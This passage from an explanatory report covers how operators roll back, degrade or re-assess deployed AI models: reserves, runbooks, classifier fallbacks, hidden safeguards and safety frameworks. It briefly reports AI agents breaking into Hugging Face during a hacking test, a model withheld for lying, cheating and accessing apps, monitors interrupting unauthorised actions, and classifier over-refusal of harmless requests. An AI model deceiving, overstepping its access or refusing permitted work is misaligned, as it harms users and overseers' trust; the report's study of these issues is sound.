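With ten servers ready, the old version takes 40 requests per second immediately and the faulty version answers the other 80. Every ten minutes, five more servers finish loading and take over 20 requests per second. The faulty version's load therefore falls from 80 requests per second to 60, 40, 20 and then zero, and it answers 120,000 requests over those 40 minutes.

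The first ten servers in reserve shorten the recovery by a third but cut the number of faulty answers by more than half. Judging a partial reserve by recovery time alone therefore underestimates its value. If the faulty version is too dangerous to leave running, the operator has to switch it off, and the last column is then the number of requests that need another fallback or go unanswered. Pausing to check behaviour at each stage would lengthen all of these times.

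An operator may have no reserve because of a default setting. GitLab's *Runway Platform Service* explains that Runway by default reduces a service that receives no traffic to zero running copies, so a team that wants a faster start has to set a minimum. The retailer can't keep servers ready for a hosted model, so it depends on the capacity reserved in its contract.

### Fast procedures and rehearsals

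A switch can be much faster when the replacement is already running at another company. GitLab's *AI Gateway* is a runbook, or written procedure, for this case. The gateway is the software that determines which model serves each AI feature. Its default models are listed in the released software, so changing them normally requires a new release, which takes about 30 to 60 minutes. In an emergency, an engineer can enter an override in the company's store of passwords and settings and rerun the latest deployment, which takes roughly two to five minutes. The override names the affected features and their replacement models, and all other features keep their defaults.

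The engineer has to check that the deployment is the latest one by comparing its code identifier with the list of recent changes. Running an older deployment would bring back older software and could undo security fixes. This would be an easy mistake because rerunning an earlier deployment is one of the two ordinary ways to roll back a service on Runway. The emergency setting also sends all traffic to the new configuration at once, so no canary protects users from a mistake in the override. After the incident, the engineer turns this setting off and removes only the new entries from the override, which may also contain older ones that GitLab still needs.

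GitLab wrote the runbook for outages at a model's provider. The runbook's example moves two features from Google's cloud to Amazon's, where they run on Claude Sonnet 4.6. If a model were misbehaving, the engineer would have to choose a different one. The runbook has no step for testing whether a feature works with the new model, so GitLab would need to have done that testing beforehand.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sets a similar target for agents, which are AI systems that act through tools. Its *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* advises companies to be able to reverse a change to an agent's prompt, tool permissions or decision limits in under five minutes. The rollback should run automatically once a person approves it or a quality measure crosses a threshold. It should restore a version the team has declared good, not simply the previous one,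 which may be only an hour old. AWS offers no data to support the target, and it sells tools for meeting it. Five minutes seems realistic for changing these settings, but in the capacity example only an operator with nearly a full reserve could replace a model that quickly.

AWS also recommends rehearsing the rollback every quarter, since a procedure that nobody has run for six months may no longer work. The retailer could send 5% of its messages to the March version for an hour on a quiet morning. Staff would time the switch, check that the order lookup still works, read some of the answers and switch back. This rehearsal would expose an expired password or an unsigned contract, which a test on saved messages would miss.

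### What does not go back

Even when the old model is running perfectly well, several things around it still need repair.

The length cap in Claude Code's prompt was meant for the new Opus 4.7, which was wordy, but it also applied to the older model. Anthropic has since told its developers to apply such instructions only to the model that needs them. If the retailer does the same, a rollback will drop the newer model's instructions automatically.

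A developer's servers often cache a processed copy of the start of a long prompt so that the model doesn't have to process it again. One model can't use another's copy, so the first requests after a rollback will probably be slower and cost more. The retailer may also save finished answers to common questions. It has to delete any that the faulty version wrote, or its website will keep showing them.

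**Stored memory.** *ConsistencyGate* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has stored 2015 as the year Alice graduated, when the right year is 2012. The agent will keep retrieving the false memory whenever the subject comes up, because it looks just as relevant as a true one. OpenAI saw some cases in which users' stored memories made GPT-4o's flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

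Deleting the false memories may not be enough. In one case in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026), three false memories led an agent to give the wrong name for a button in a business program. One repair method deleted all three, but the agent gave the same wrong answer. Two cruder methods also removed useful context, and the agent gave a different wrong answer. The agent got the name right only when the paper's own method also discarded two later steps that relied on the memories and repeated the lookup. This is a single case chosen to illustrate the method, but the retailer could have the same problem if the assistant had summarised a false promise in a customer's file. To find the affected entries, the retailer needs to know when the assistant wrote each one and from what source. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, notes that typical logs don't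 include this information.

**Conversations in progress.** After a rollback, the old model has to continue conversations that the newer model began. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of switching models mid-conversation in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* by having one model write the early replies and another write the last. On a test of following several instructions at once, switching changed the success rate by between −8 and +13 percentage points, compared with having the second model write the whole conversation. In the case closest to a rollback, Gemini 2.5 Flash took over from the newer Gemini 3 Flash and scored 8.6 points higher than it did on its own.

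This result is encouraging, but the earlier replies came from a model that was working normally. Khraishi and colleagues also found that models sometimes stuck to earlier answers even when given the correct source text. After a fault, the retailer may do better to start affected conversations over. Khraishi and colleagues recommend replaying old conversations through a replacement model before switching to it, and monitoring its first replies after the switch.

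A fine-tuned version is a copy of a model that a customer has trained further on its own examples. That training doesn't carry over to an older model, so a customer who has fine-tuned only the newer model would have to repeat the training on the older one, which may no longer be possible. From January 6, 2027, OpenAI will stop accepting new jobs on its self-service fine-tuning platform, even from active customers. Existing fine-tuned versions will shut down when the models they came from do.

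**Actions already taken.** *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring something exactly: somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever undoes the action must already have the power to write that state back, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. A log of refunds, for example, doesn't give anyone the power to take the money back. If the assistant emailed one customer's address to another, deleting the email doesn't make the recipient forget what they read.

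Restoring a saved copy can do new damage. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a file to its state before an agent's edit, they also erased legitimate changes made since. Merging the versions kept later changes in separate paragraphs but did not resolve overlapping edits. If the retailer restored Monday's order database on Wednesday, it would lose Tuesday's real orders. It should instead correct, one by one, the entries the faulty version made.

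### How old versions disappear

Once a developer retires an older version, requests to it return an error. OpenAI includes planned shutdown dates in the model information that customers' software can read, so the retailer could automatically check each day whether any of its replacement models is due to be shut down. Stored prompts can also become unavailable. OpenAI scheduled its service for storing reusable prompts to close on November 30, 2026, and told customers to move the text into their own software. After the closure, a rollback record that only pointed to a prompt stored there could no longer be used to recover the text.

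A developer can quickly restore an earlier model that it is still able to serve, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o while the company watched how many did (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) reported that Altman announced further changes on August 12. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reported that GPT-4o was now on every paying user's menu by default and that Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any later removal. OpenAI reversed the removal because of customer complaints, not a safety failure. The reversal was presumably easier because OpenAI was still serving the model to outside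 developers.

OpenAI (2026) gave users fifteen days' notice, announcing on January 29 that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13 and saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Business and education customers could use it until April 3 inside custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose. *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that existing conversations moved to newer models by default. Developers kept their access, but on October 14 OpenAI gave them three months' notice that it would end, half the notice its policy promises for generally available models.

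A developer can retire a model without losing it. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic still retires models because the cost and complexity of serving them grow roughly in proportion to their number. It retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but made an exception to keep it accessible. Paying users of the Claude app can still choose the model, and developers can request access. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* does not commit to keeping other retired models available in this way.

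Restoring an earlier version takes more than its stored weights. The version is ready to serve when enough servers have loaded it, current software can still run it, its prompt, tools and classifiers work, and somebody has tested the whole system recently. In some cases, OpenAI may sell a customer dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date. Without such an agreement, the retailer can't obtain a hosted model's weights or make the developer load them, so it should treat a retired version as unavailable.

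## How can service be reduced in steps instead of switched off?

Graceful degradation means reducing a service in planned steps so that its most important functions continue. The table lists six reductions, from the narrowest to the broadest.

| Step | What risk it removes | What customers lose |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Block one kind of request | Harm from those requests, as far as a classifier can recognise them | Answers to those requests and to harmless ones that look similar |
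| 2. Remove a tool or feature | Harmful actions through that tool, though the assistant can still say something false | The function itself, such as instant refunds |
| 3. Restrict users | Harm from particular accounts, or from everyone outside an approved list | The whole service, for the people excluded |
| 4. Switch to a less capable model | Harm that depends on the better model's abilities, or a fault that only it has | Quality on difficult questions |
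| 5. Use ordinary software or people | Faults in the language model | Speed, and free conversation if a menu replaces it |
| 6. Shut down | All further harm from the service | Everything |

The retailer doesn't have to take these steps in order. If the assistant is overpaying refunds, step 2 stops the payments within minutes, and the assistant can keep answering delivery questions. If the assistant has shown one customer's address to another, it could do so again in any conversation, so the retailer should go straight to step 5 until it knows the cause. A sensible rule is to start with the narrowest step that is sure to stop the harm, then restore functions as the cause becomes clear. Early in an incident, that step will often be broader than the retailer turns out to have needed.

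Steps 3 and 4 can go in either order. Switching to a weaker model makes the service slightly worse for every customer, while restricting users cuts off a few customers completely. Restricting users makes sense when a handful of accounts cause the harm, but it doesn't help when the model gives ordinary customers wrong answers.

A developer can also impose step 3 on a deployer. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* covers the models that OpenAI rates High or Critical for hacking ability. If suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access, and requests then return an error. If a business attaches a separate identifier to each of its users, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, the whole business may lose access. If the retailer sent none, one customer who tried to use its assistant for hacking could cause every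 customer to lose it, and the retailer would need its second target, from another developer.

### How a single request falls back

Steps 1 and 4 work well together: the developer blocks one kind of request on its strongest model and lets a weaker model answer it. Anthropic launched Fable 5 this way, arguing that an answer from Claude Opus 4.8 is much better for the user than a refusal. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes the current process for businesses that connect their own software to Claude:

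1. A classifier checks the request.
2. If the classifier declines it, the response normally gives a category: cybersecurity, biology, development of competing AI models, extraction of the model's reasoning, or other harms. Some refusals have no category.
3. If the business has asked for the default fallback, Anthropic's servers send the same request to the model that Anthropic recommends for that category. The business can instead name up to three models, which the servers try in order. Each must be on the list of permitted fallbacks that Anthropic publishes for the original model.
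4. The response names the model that answered, and a usage record lists every attempt.
5. For about an hour, later turns in the conversation may go directly to the fallback model, because the original would probably decline them too. Anthropic doesn't guarantee this, so the business's software must be ready for either model.

The check covers everything the model reads, including stored memory, files and search results. A supplier's safety sheet for a drain cleaner could in principle trigger it, even if the customer only asked about delivery.

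At launch, Opus 4.8 was the only fallback model, but the fallback now depends on the subject of the request. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, requests about biology or developing advanced AI models go to Opus 5, and requests about offensive hacking go to Opus 4.8. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning get no fallback. The weaker models also have classifiers. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 can pass hacking requests to Opus 4.8, but answers most biology questions itself because it is less capable than Fable 5 at long research tasks.

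With the default setting, the retailer doesn't have to maintain a list, but a model it has never tested may answer its customers. The retailer can avoid this by naming a model, though it may have few to choose from. UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, part of the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, lists Opus 4.8 as the only permitted fallback for Fable 5. Since Anthropic sends biology requests to Opus 5, either the manual is out of date or the list of permitted fallbacks is narrower than the default routing. The retailer should look up that list before it enters a name in its rollback record. It should also check that the named model supports every feature its requests use, because Anthropic's servers generally reject a request with unsupported features before it reaches any model.

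In Anthropic's own apps, a blocked request switches the conversation to a weaker model by default. The user sees a notice, the answer is labeled with the model that wrote it, and the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user changes it back. If the user has turned switching off, a blocked request pauses the conversation instead. Businesses that use the API get no fallback unless they turn it on in each request. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, warn that features such as retry buttons often build their own requests and can leave the setting out.

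### Failures that trigger no fallback

Only a classifier's refusal triggers this mechanism. If Fable 5 is overloaded, has a server error or reaches the customer's rate limit (a cap on requests in a given period), the customer receives an error. The mechanism therefore doesn't cover the most common causes of an outage, and it presumably doesn't cover the suspension of a whole model, as happened to Fable 5 in June. For these, the retailer has to write its own software to detect the error and switch models.

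The fallback model can be overloaded too. Anthropic's servers then skip it and return the original refusal, along with the name of a model that the business can try directly. Anthropic advises businesses to base the fallback model's rate limits on the number of refusals they expect, but the retailer needs more capacity than that because later turns also go to the fallback model. Suppose the classifier declines a message in 6 conversations a minute, and each of those customers sends 4 more messages within the hour. The fallback model then receives 30 requests a minute, five times the number of refusals. If a change to the classifier doubled the refusals, the fallback model would receive 60 requests a minute, and a limit of 40 would leave a third of them unanswered.

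The retailer might not notice refusals, because a refusal technically counts as a successful response. A monitor that looks for server errors will show nothing wrong while customers receive empty replies. Anthropic recommends recording each refusal and each answer from a fallback model, and raising an alarm when the gap between the two counts grows. Large overnight jobs sent as a batch have no automatic fallback, so the retailer would have to collect the refused items and resubmit them to another model.

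### False positives and the August 2026 biology update

A false positive is a harmless request that the classifier blocks. Even an accurate classifier produces many of them, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and the classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it blocks 95 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. Reducing the wrongly blocked requests by 85% would still leave about 1,500, or about 16 for every harmful request caught. Nearly everyone affected has done nothing wrong, which is a good reason to prefer a fallback to a refusal.

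Anthropic accepted many false positives in order to release Fable 5 sooner. At launch it blocked almost all biology requests, including everyday health questions. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Over the summer the company rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, describing harmless uses in detail, and asked internal and external experts to comment. It then retrained the classifier on new data and checked that it still generally blocked harmful requests and "dual-use" research, which could serve either medicine or weapons.

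In Anthropic's testing, the August update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Most of the fallbacks it removed were presumably false positives, because the first classifier was so broad. But the figure doesn't show whether the new classifier misses more harmful requests. The update helped people asking about symptoms or lab results the most. It helped professional biologists less, because questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

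Anthropic also released the update in stages, changing the classifier in its own apps and on its own platform on August 6, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms to follow. For a while, the same question about a blood test could go to different models depending on where the customer had bought access to Fable 5. A retailer that tests on one platform and serves customers on another could find that its test results don't match what customers get.

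False positives can also cost customers money. At launch, Anthropic didn't charge for requests that a classifier blocked before any output. It now charges for them in three categories, including biology, where it measures few false positives. It says the change is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. A customer whose biology request is wrongly blocked may therefore pay for both the refusal and the fallback model's answer.

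The harm can be much greater in an emergency. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models in its response, but they refused, so it used an open Chinese model instead. Anthropic lets security teams and life-science organisations apply for access with fewer restrictions, but this helps only if they get approval before they need it. A company that might need an AI model to respond to a break-in should therefore apply in advance, or test a model that it can run itself.

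### The hidden limits on Fable 5

Fable 5 initially had another safeguard, which users couldn't see. It applied to requests for help with building advanced AI models, including the software that spreads training over many machines. Willison (2026) preserved the original wording from the system card, the safety document that Anthropic published with the model. The safeguard made Fable 5 itself less effective by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity as it ran, or applying a small amount of extra training, whereas the biology and cybersecurity safeguards handed requests to another model. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

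A log of which model answered would reveal a hidden fallback, but it would not have revealed the change here, because it would have named the correct model even though a weakened version of that model gave the answer.

Researchers objected within hours of the release on June 9, and *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collects several of their arguments. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called it "appalling" to lose access for his work in this way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate safety concerns to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for the same kind of research, which would increase its advantage over everyone else.

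Anthropic reversed the policy the next day and apologised. In a statement that Willison also reproduced, it promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that business customers would receive a reason for each refusal. On June 11 it revised its *System Card* (2026) to match. The revised version still records that early prototypes of the hidden safeguard caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning. Weakening a model while it runs is evidently harder to control than sending the request to a different model whose behaviour is already known.

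### Which model did the evaluators test?

Even the visible fallbacks caused problems for organisations that evaluate AI models. Claude Code recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had produced the answer. Evaluators who used the programming interface received a refusal and had to decide whether to count it as a failure or retry the task on Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reported what several evaluators found. The table adds two figures from Anthropic.

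| Who measured | What they counted | Share that Fable 5 refused or handed over |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | User sessions at launch | Less than 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks in its general Intelligence Index | About 8% |
| Anthropic | Attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks | 20.9% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for AI agents | About 35% |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

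These rates differ because benchmarks contain far more science and security questions than ordinary conversations do, and because a long task gives the classifier more chances to flag something. The retailer therefore can't take its own rate from any of them and will have to measure it.

The scoring method sometimes made a large difference. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second when Vals AI had Opus 4.8 answer the questions Fable 5 refused. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, Fable 5 scored 55.56% and ranked 94th. On Vals AI's overall index, the two methods gave 75.14% and 74.92%. The average barely reflected a near-total loss of service in one field, just as an accuracy score can fail to show negative flips.

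Anthropic's Terminal-Bench results show roughly how much the fallbacks reduce capability. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, while Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, scored 88.0%. Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%, so the safeguards removed 3.7 points of the newer model's 5.3-point lead. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of ordinary software repairs, they lowered the score by only 0.3 points.

Test software and Anthropic's interface have since improved. The UK AI Security Institute's tool now records which model produced each answer and can stop a test when a model refuses. Without such a record, the institute warns, a refusal typically scores zero and looks like a failed task. When Anthropic's interface launched, if a classifier blocked a streamed answer before any text appeared, the usage record showed the switch but the stream did not. The stream now begins with a marker. The retailer should save the name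 of the answering model for each of its 200 test messages, or it may credit Fable 5 with answers from Opus 4.8.

### OpenAI's rerouting and safety checks

In September 2025, OpenAI began moving emotionally sensitive ChatGPT conversations to a more cautious model, and many paying users complained, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*. Nick Turley, who led ChatGPT, answered that it would name the active model if users asked, as quoted in Digitpatrox's *OpenAI is routing GPT-4o to safety models when it detects harmful activities*. This is weak disclosure, because users have to suspect a switch before they ask about it.

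In early 2026, OpenAI also rerouted suspicious cybersecurity work from GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, to the less capable GPT-5.2. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, only a test version of the command-line tool displayed notices of the rerouting at first, and other products were to follow within days. The restriction applied to whole accounts, though OpenAI planned to check individual requests in most cases later. Users could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by verifying their identity.

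While an additional safety check was running, OpenAI let GPT-5.6 users wait or retry with the faster, less capable GPT-5.6 Luna. The company promised that this control would not switch models without telling the user. A later version of OpenAI's page *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* no longer mentions the retry option. A check may now delay a response or prevent the user from seeing it.

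For the more powerful Astra, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a monitor that can also interrupt the model's own unauthorised actions. Users of ChatGPT or Codex may be able to review an action and continue, but a task running through the API stops. OpenAI expects the monitor to interrupt some legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. A retailer that builds on these models should plan to switch models itself and to handle tasks that stop halfway. If the assistant has recorded a refund but not yet paid it, the replacement model needs that record before it takes over.

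### Silent substitution or disclosure?

Anthropic had a serious argument for hiding its safeguard. Attackers can probe a visible safeguard and learn something about what it blocks from each notice, so the developer has to make it more robust before release, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, so it can be released sooner and affect fewer harmless requests. After the reversal, Anthropic told Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers, which supports the argument that a visible safeguard affects more harmless requests.

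But the 0.03% estimate understates the harm of weakening answers without telling users, because it counts only the weakened answers. An AI researcher who got a poor answer from Fable 5 couldn't tell whether the safeguard had weakened it or the model had made an ordinary mistake, so every researcher in the field had reason to doubt every answer, including the great majority the safeguard hadn't affected. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert wrote that he could no longer trust the model for his own work. He found the visible fallbacks frustrating but consistent, and asked why Anthropic hadn't used one for AI research too.

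Blocking requests without telling users also makes the safeguard harder to correct. Anthropic uses reports of wrongly blocked requests to narrow its classifiers, and users can't report a block they don't know about. The developer can still run its own tests on the classifier, but it won't get complaints from people whose work those tests didn't anticipate.

Disclosure doesn't resolve Howard's complaint that Anthropic restricts others from research it carries out itself. Willison welcomed the reversal but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

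The case for disclosing the switch seems stronger, at least when a safeguard covers a whole field of work. A developer can name the model that answered without publishing the details of what triggered the switch, as Anthropic now does. Attackers still learn that something triggered it, so the classifier has to be strong enough to stop them even when they know this. Silence is easier to defend when the developer is investigating a single account for an attack, because other customers then have no reason to doubt their answers.

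The retailer faces the same choice with its customers. Anthropic's notice goes to the retailer's software, and customers see only what the retailer decides to display. Most customers don't need the model's name, but they do need to know that the assistant can't pay refunds today and that a member of staff will reply by tomorrow.

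## What happens when a model fails re-assessment?

A re-assessment is a repeated check that a model still meets its requirements. It usually follows a material change to the system, an expiry date, or new evidence about what the model can do or what harm it causes. The retailer could face all three in one winter. It might rewrite the assistant's prompt in January, its rollback record expires on March 1, and a customer might find a new way to get an undeserved refund at any time.

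The consequences of a failure depend on who set the requirement. If a formal approval depends on the re-assessment, a failure can end the company's legal right to sell the system. Most general-purpose models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have no such approval to lose. Developers test these models against policies they wrote themselves. Some AI companies are certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, but the certification applies to how the company manages AI, not to any particular model.

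### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a certification scheme. It sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. The developer, which the Act calls the "provider", must assess a system against these requirements before selling it. The retailer's delivery assistant would probably not count as high-risk, but a system that ranked the retailer's job applicants would.

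Even high-risk systems often have no certificate. For hiring, credit and most other uses on the Act's list, the provider does its own assessment and signs a declaration. Outside inspectors, which the Act calls notified bodies, issue certificates mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need outside approval. A certificate lasts at most four years for a listed use and five years for a regulated product, and the notified body can extend it only after a re-assessment.

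A provider also needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If the provider of the hiring system replaces its model overnight with one from another developer, and the new model ranks applicants differently, this could well be a substantial modification. The provider would then need a new assessment in the middle of an incident. If it had described and tested the replacement in the original assessment, it could argue that the change was planned. Returning to an earlier version may raise the same problem, because the earlier assessment presumably covered that version with its old prompt and tools.

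If a notified body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline that the body sets. The body must give reasons, and the provider can appeal. Even before that decision, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately bring it into line, withdraw it, disable it or recall it. Withdrawal only stops further supply, so existing customers keep the faulty system, whereas a recall takes it back from them or puts it out of use. Deployers must also suspend use if they have reason to think that the system, used as instructed, puts people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. A company that ranks applicants with AI therefore needs another way to rank them in case it has to stop using the system.

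These rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts.

### The EU Code of Practice

General-purpose models fall under separate parts of the Act, which have applied since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. The Code's safety and security chapter covers "systemic" risks, which are large-scale harms such as help with biological weapons or people losing control of an AI system. A signatory decides in advance how much of each risk it will accept, allows a safety margin, and then checks the model against those limits.

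If the risk is no longer acceptable, or soon won't be, the signatory must bring it back to an acceptable level before it proceeds. The Code asks it to:

- hold the model back, restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary;
- add safety or security measures;
- go through the risk assessment again.

Under the Code, a signatory must update its report on a model already on the market when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has undermined the case for accepting the risk. Possible causes include a serious incident, a new tool that makes the model more capable, or evidence that the earlier tests were misleading. If the signatory deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. The Code sets separate deadlines for reporting serious incidents.

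The Code does not require developers to replace a recalled model, so a developer could comply and still leave its customers without a substitute. The Code also lets each signatory write its own acceptance criteria. A company with lax criteria would rarely find its model unacceptable, though it must justify the criteria to the EU's AI Office.

### Anthropic's policy before and after February 2026

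In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic once made an unusually definite promise about models already in service. The policy set capability thresholds and matched each to a standard of safeguards. For example, a model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training to make and use a biological weapon needed the safeguards of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which protect against misuse and theft of the model weights.

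Anthropic tested existing models as well as new ones. It ran a full assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully tested. A model met this standard through either a fourfold increase in effective compute (which combines training compute with improvements in algorithms) or six months of accumulated progress in fine-tuning, prompting and similar techniques. The second criterion could apply to a deployed model whose weights hadn't changed. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was safely below a threshold, it treated the model as having crossed it.

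Section 6.2 of the policy covered a model that needed ASL-3 safeguards before they were ready:

1. Anthropic could use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. It might block some answers, switch to a less capable model for one subject, or make its monitoring more sensitive. If several measures were safe enough, it would choose the one that changed the service least for customers.
2. If no interim measure was adequate, Anthropic would "de-deploy" the model and replace it with one below the threshold. The original could return once it met the standard.
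3. If Anthropic couldn't protect the weights well enough against theft, it would delete them.

Anthropic expected to need the second and third steps only rarely. The second step also required a model that was below the threshold and not yet retired.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3.0. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, compares the two. The new version drops the implied promise to pause if Anthropic can't keep risks acceptable, and it presents many of the stronger future safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic still commits, whatever its competitors do, to keep at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds. It also promises a Risk Report every three to six months covering all its publicly deployed models, and a public list of nonbinding safety goals.

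It is less clear what happened to section 6.2. Neither Anthropic's explanation of the rewrite nor its change notes up to version 3.3 (May 26, 2026) mention the promise to replace a deployed model. Williams and Freund think it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it couldn't meet the commitments it kept. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic may pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but the clarification doesn't require it to. Customers therefore can't count on the old promise still being in force. In practice, Anthropic still uses one of the interim measures, routing certain subjects from Fable 5 to less capable models.

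Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials didn't settle the matter either, partly because more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Second, governments had moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Third, one company might be unable to provide the safeguards needed at higher levels. A RAND report on protecting model weights, for example, describes its own highest security standard as "currently not possible".

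Williams and Freund point out that the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. Any re-assessment can create this incentive when the company that runs the test also bears the consequences of a failure.

Williams and Freund still criticize the new version. They argue that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because a report that admits the risk will attract less scrutiny than a broken promise. They also note that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and that Anthropic still largely grades itself. But the old promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold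 without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund eventually decided that an honest statement of limits was better than a commitment Anthropic wouldn't keep. Anthropic has since strengthened the oversight a little in version 3.2, which lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request an outside review of a Risk Report.

The argument about competitors seems weaker against replacing a deployed model than against pausing development. A developer that returns to an older model for a few weeks loses revenue and annoys its customers, but it can continue its research, whereas it may fall permanently behind if it stops training new models. Anthropic could probably have kept a clear promise to replace unsafe models while dropping the promise to pause.

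### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI has to reconsider a deployed model if it significantly changes how it offers the model, for instance by letting customers fine-tune it, so that the earlier assessment no longer fits. It also has to assess any update that brings an unexpectedly large gain in capability. The framework focuses on release decisions and is less specific than Anthropic's old policy about what would replace a deployed model that fails.

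OpenAI applied the framework to GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026, before release. In August it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for hacking. It expanded its testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI then confirmed that the model was at the Critical level and released it on September 3 with stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). It planned to limit access to the most advanced hacking capabilities to a group of testers at first. Under this framework, a model that reaches a threshold needs more safeguards but may still be released.

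The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) relies on a "safety case", a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. When a model reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels, a governance body must approve the safety case before general release. After release, Google DeepMind expects to revise the case and the safeguards as it gets new test results and learns more about possible threats. If the available safeguards aren't sufficient, it may pause deployment or further development. Google DeepMind explains more fully than OpenAI how it would keep an assessment up to date, but neither company specifies which model customers would get instead.

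### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). OpenAI had planned to bring it to ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool, in October. Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks the model performs without human help.

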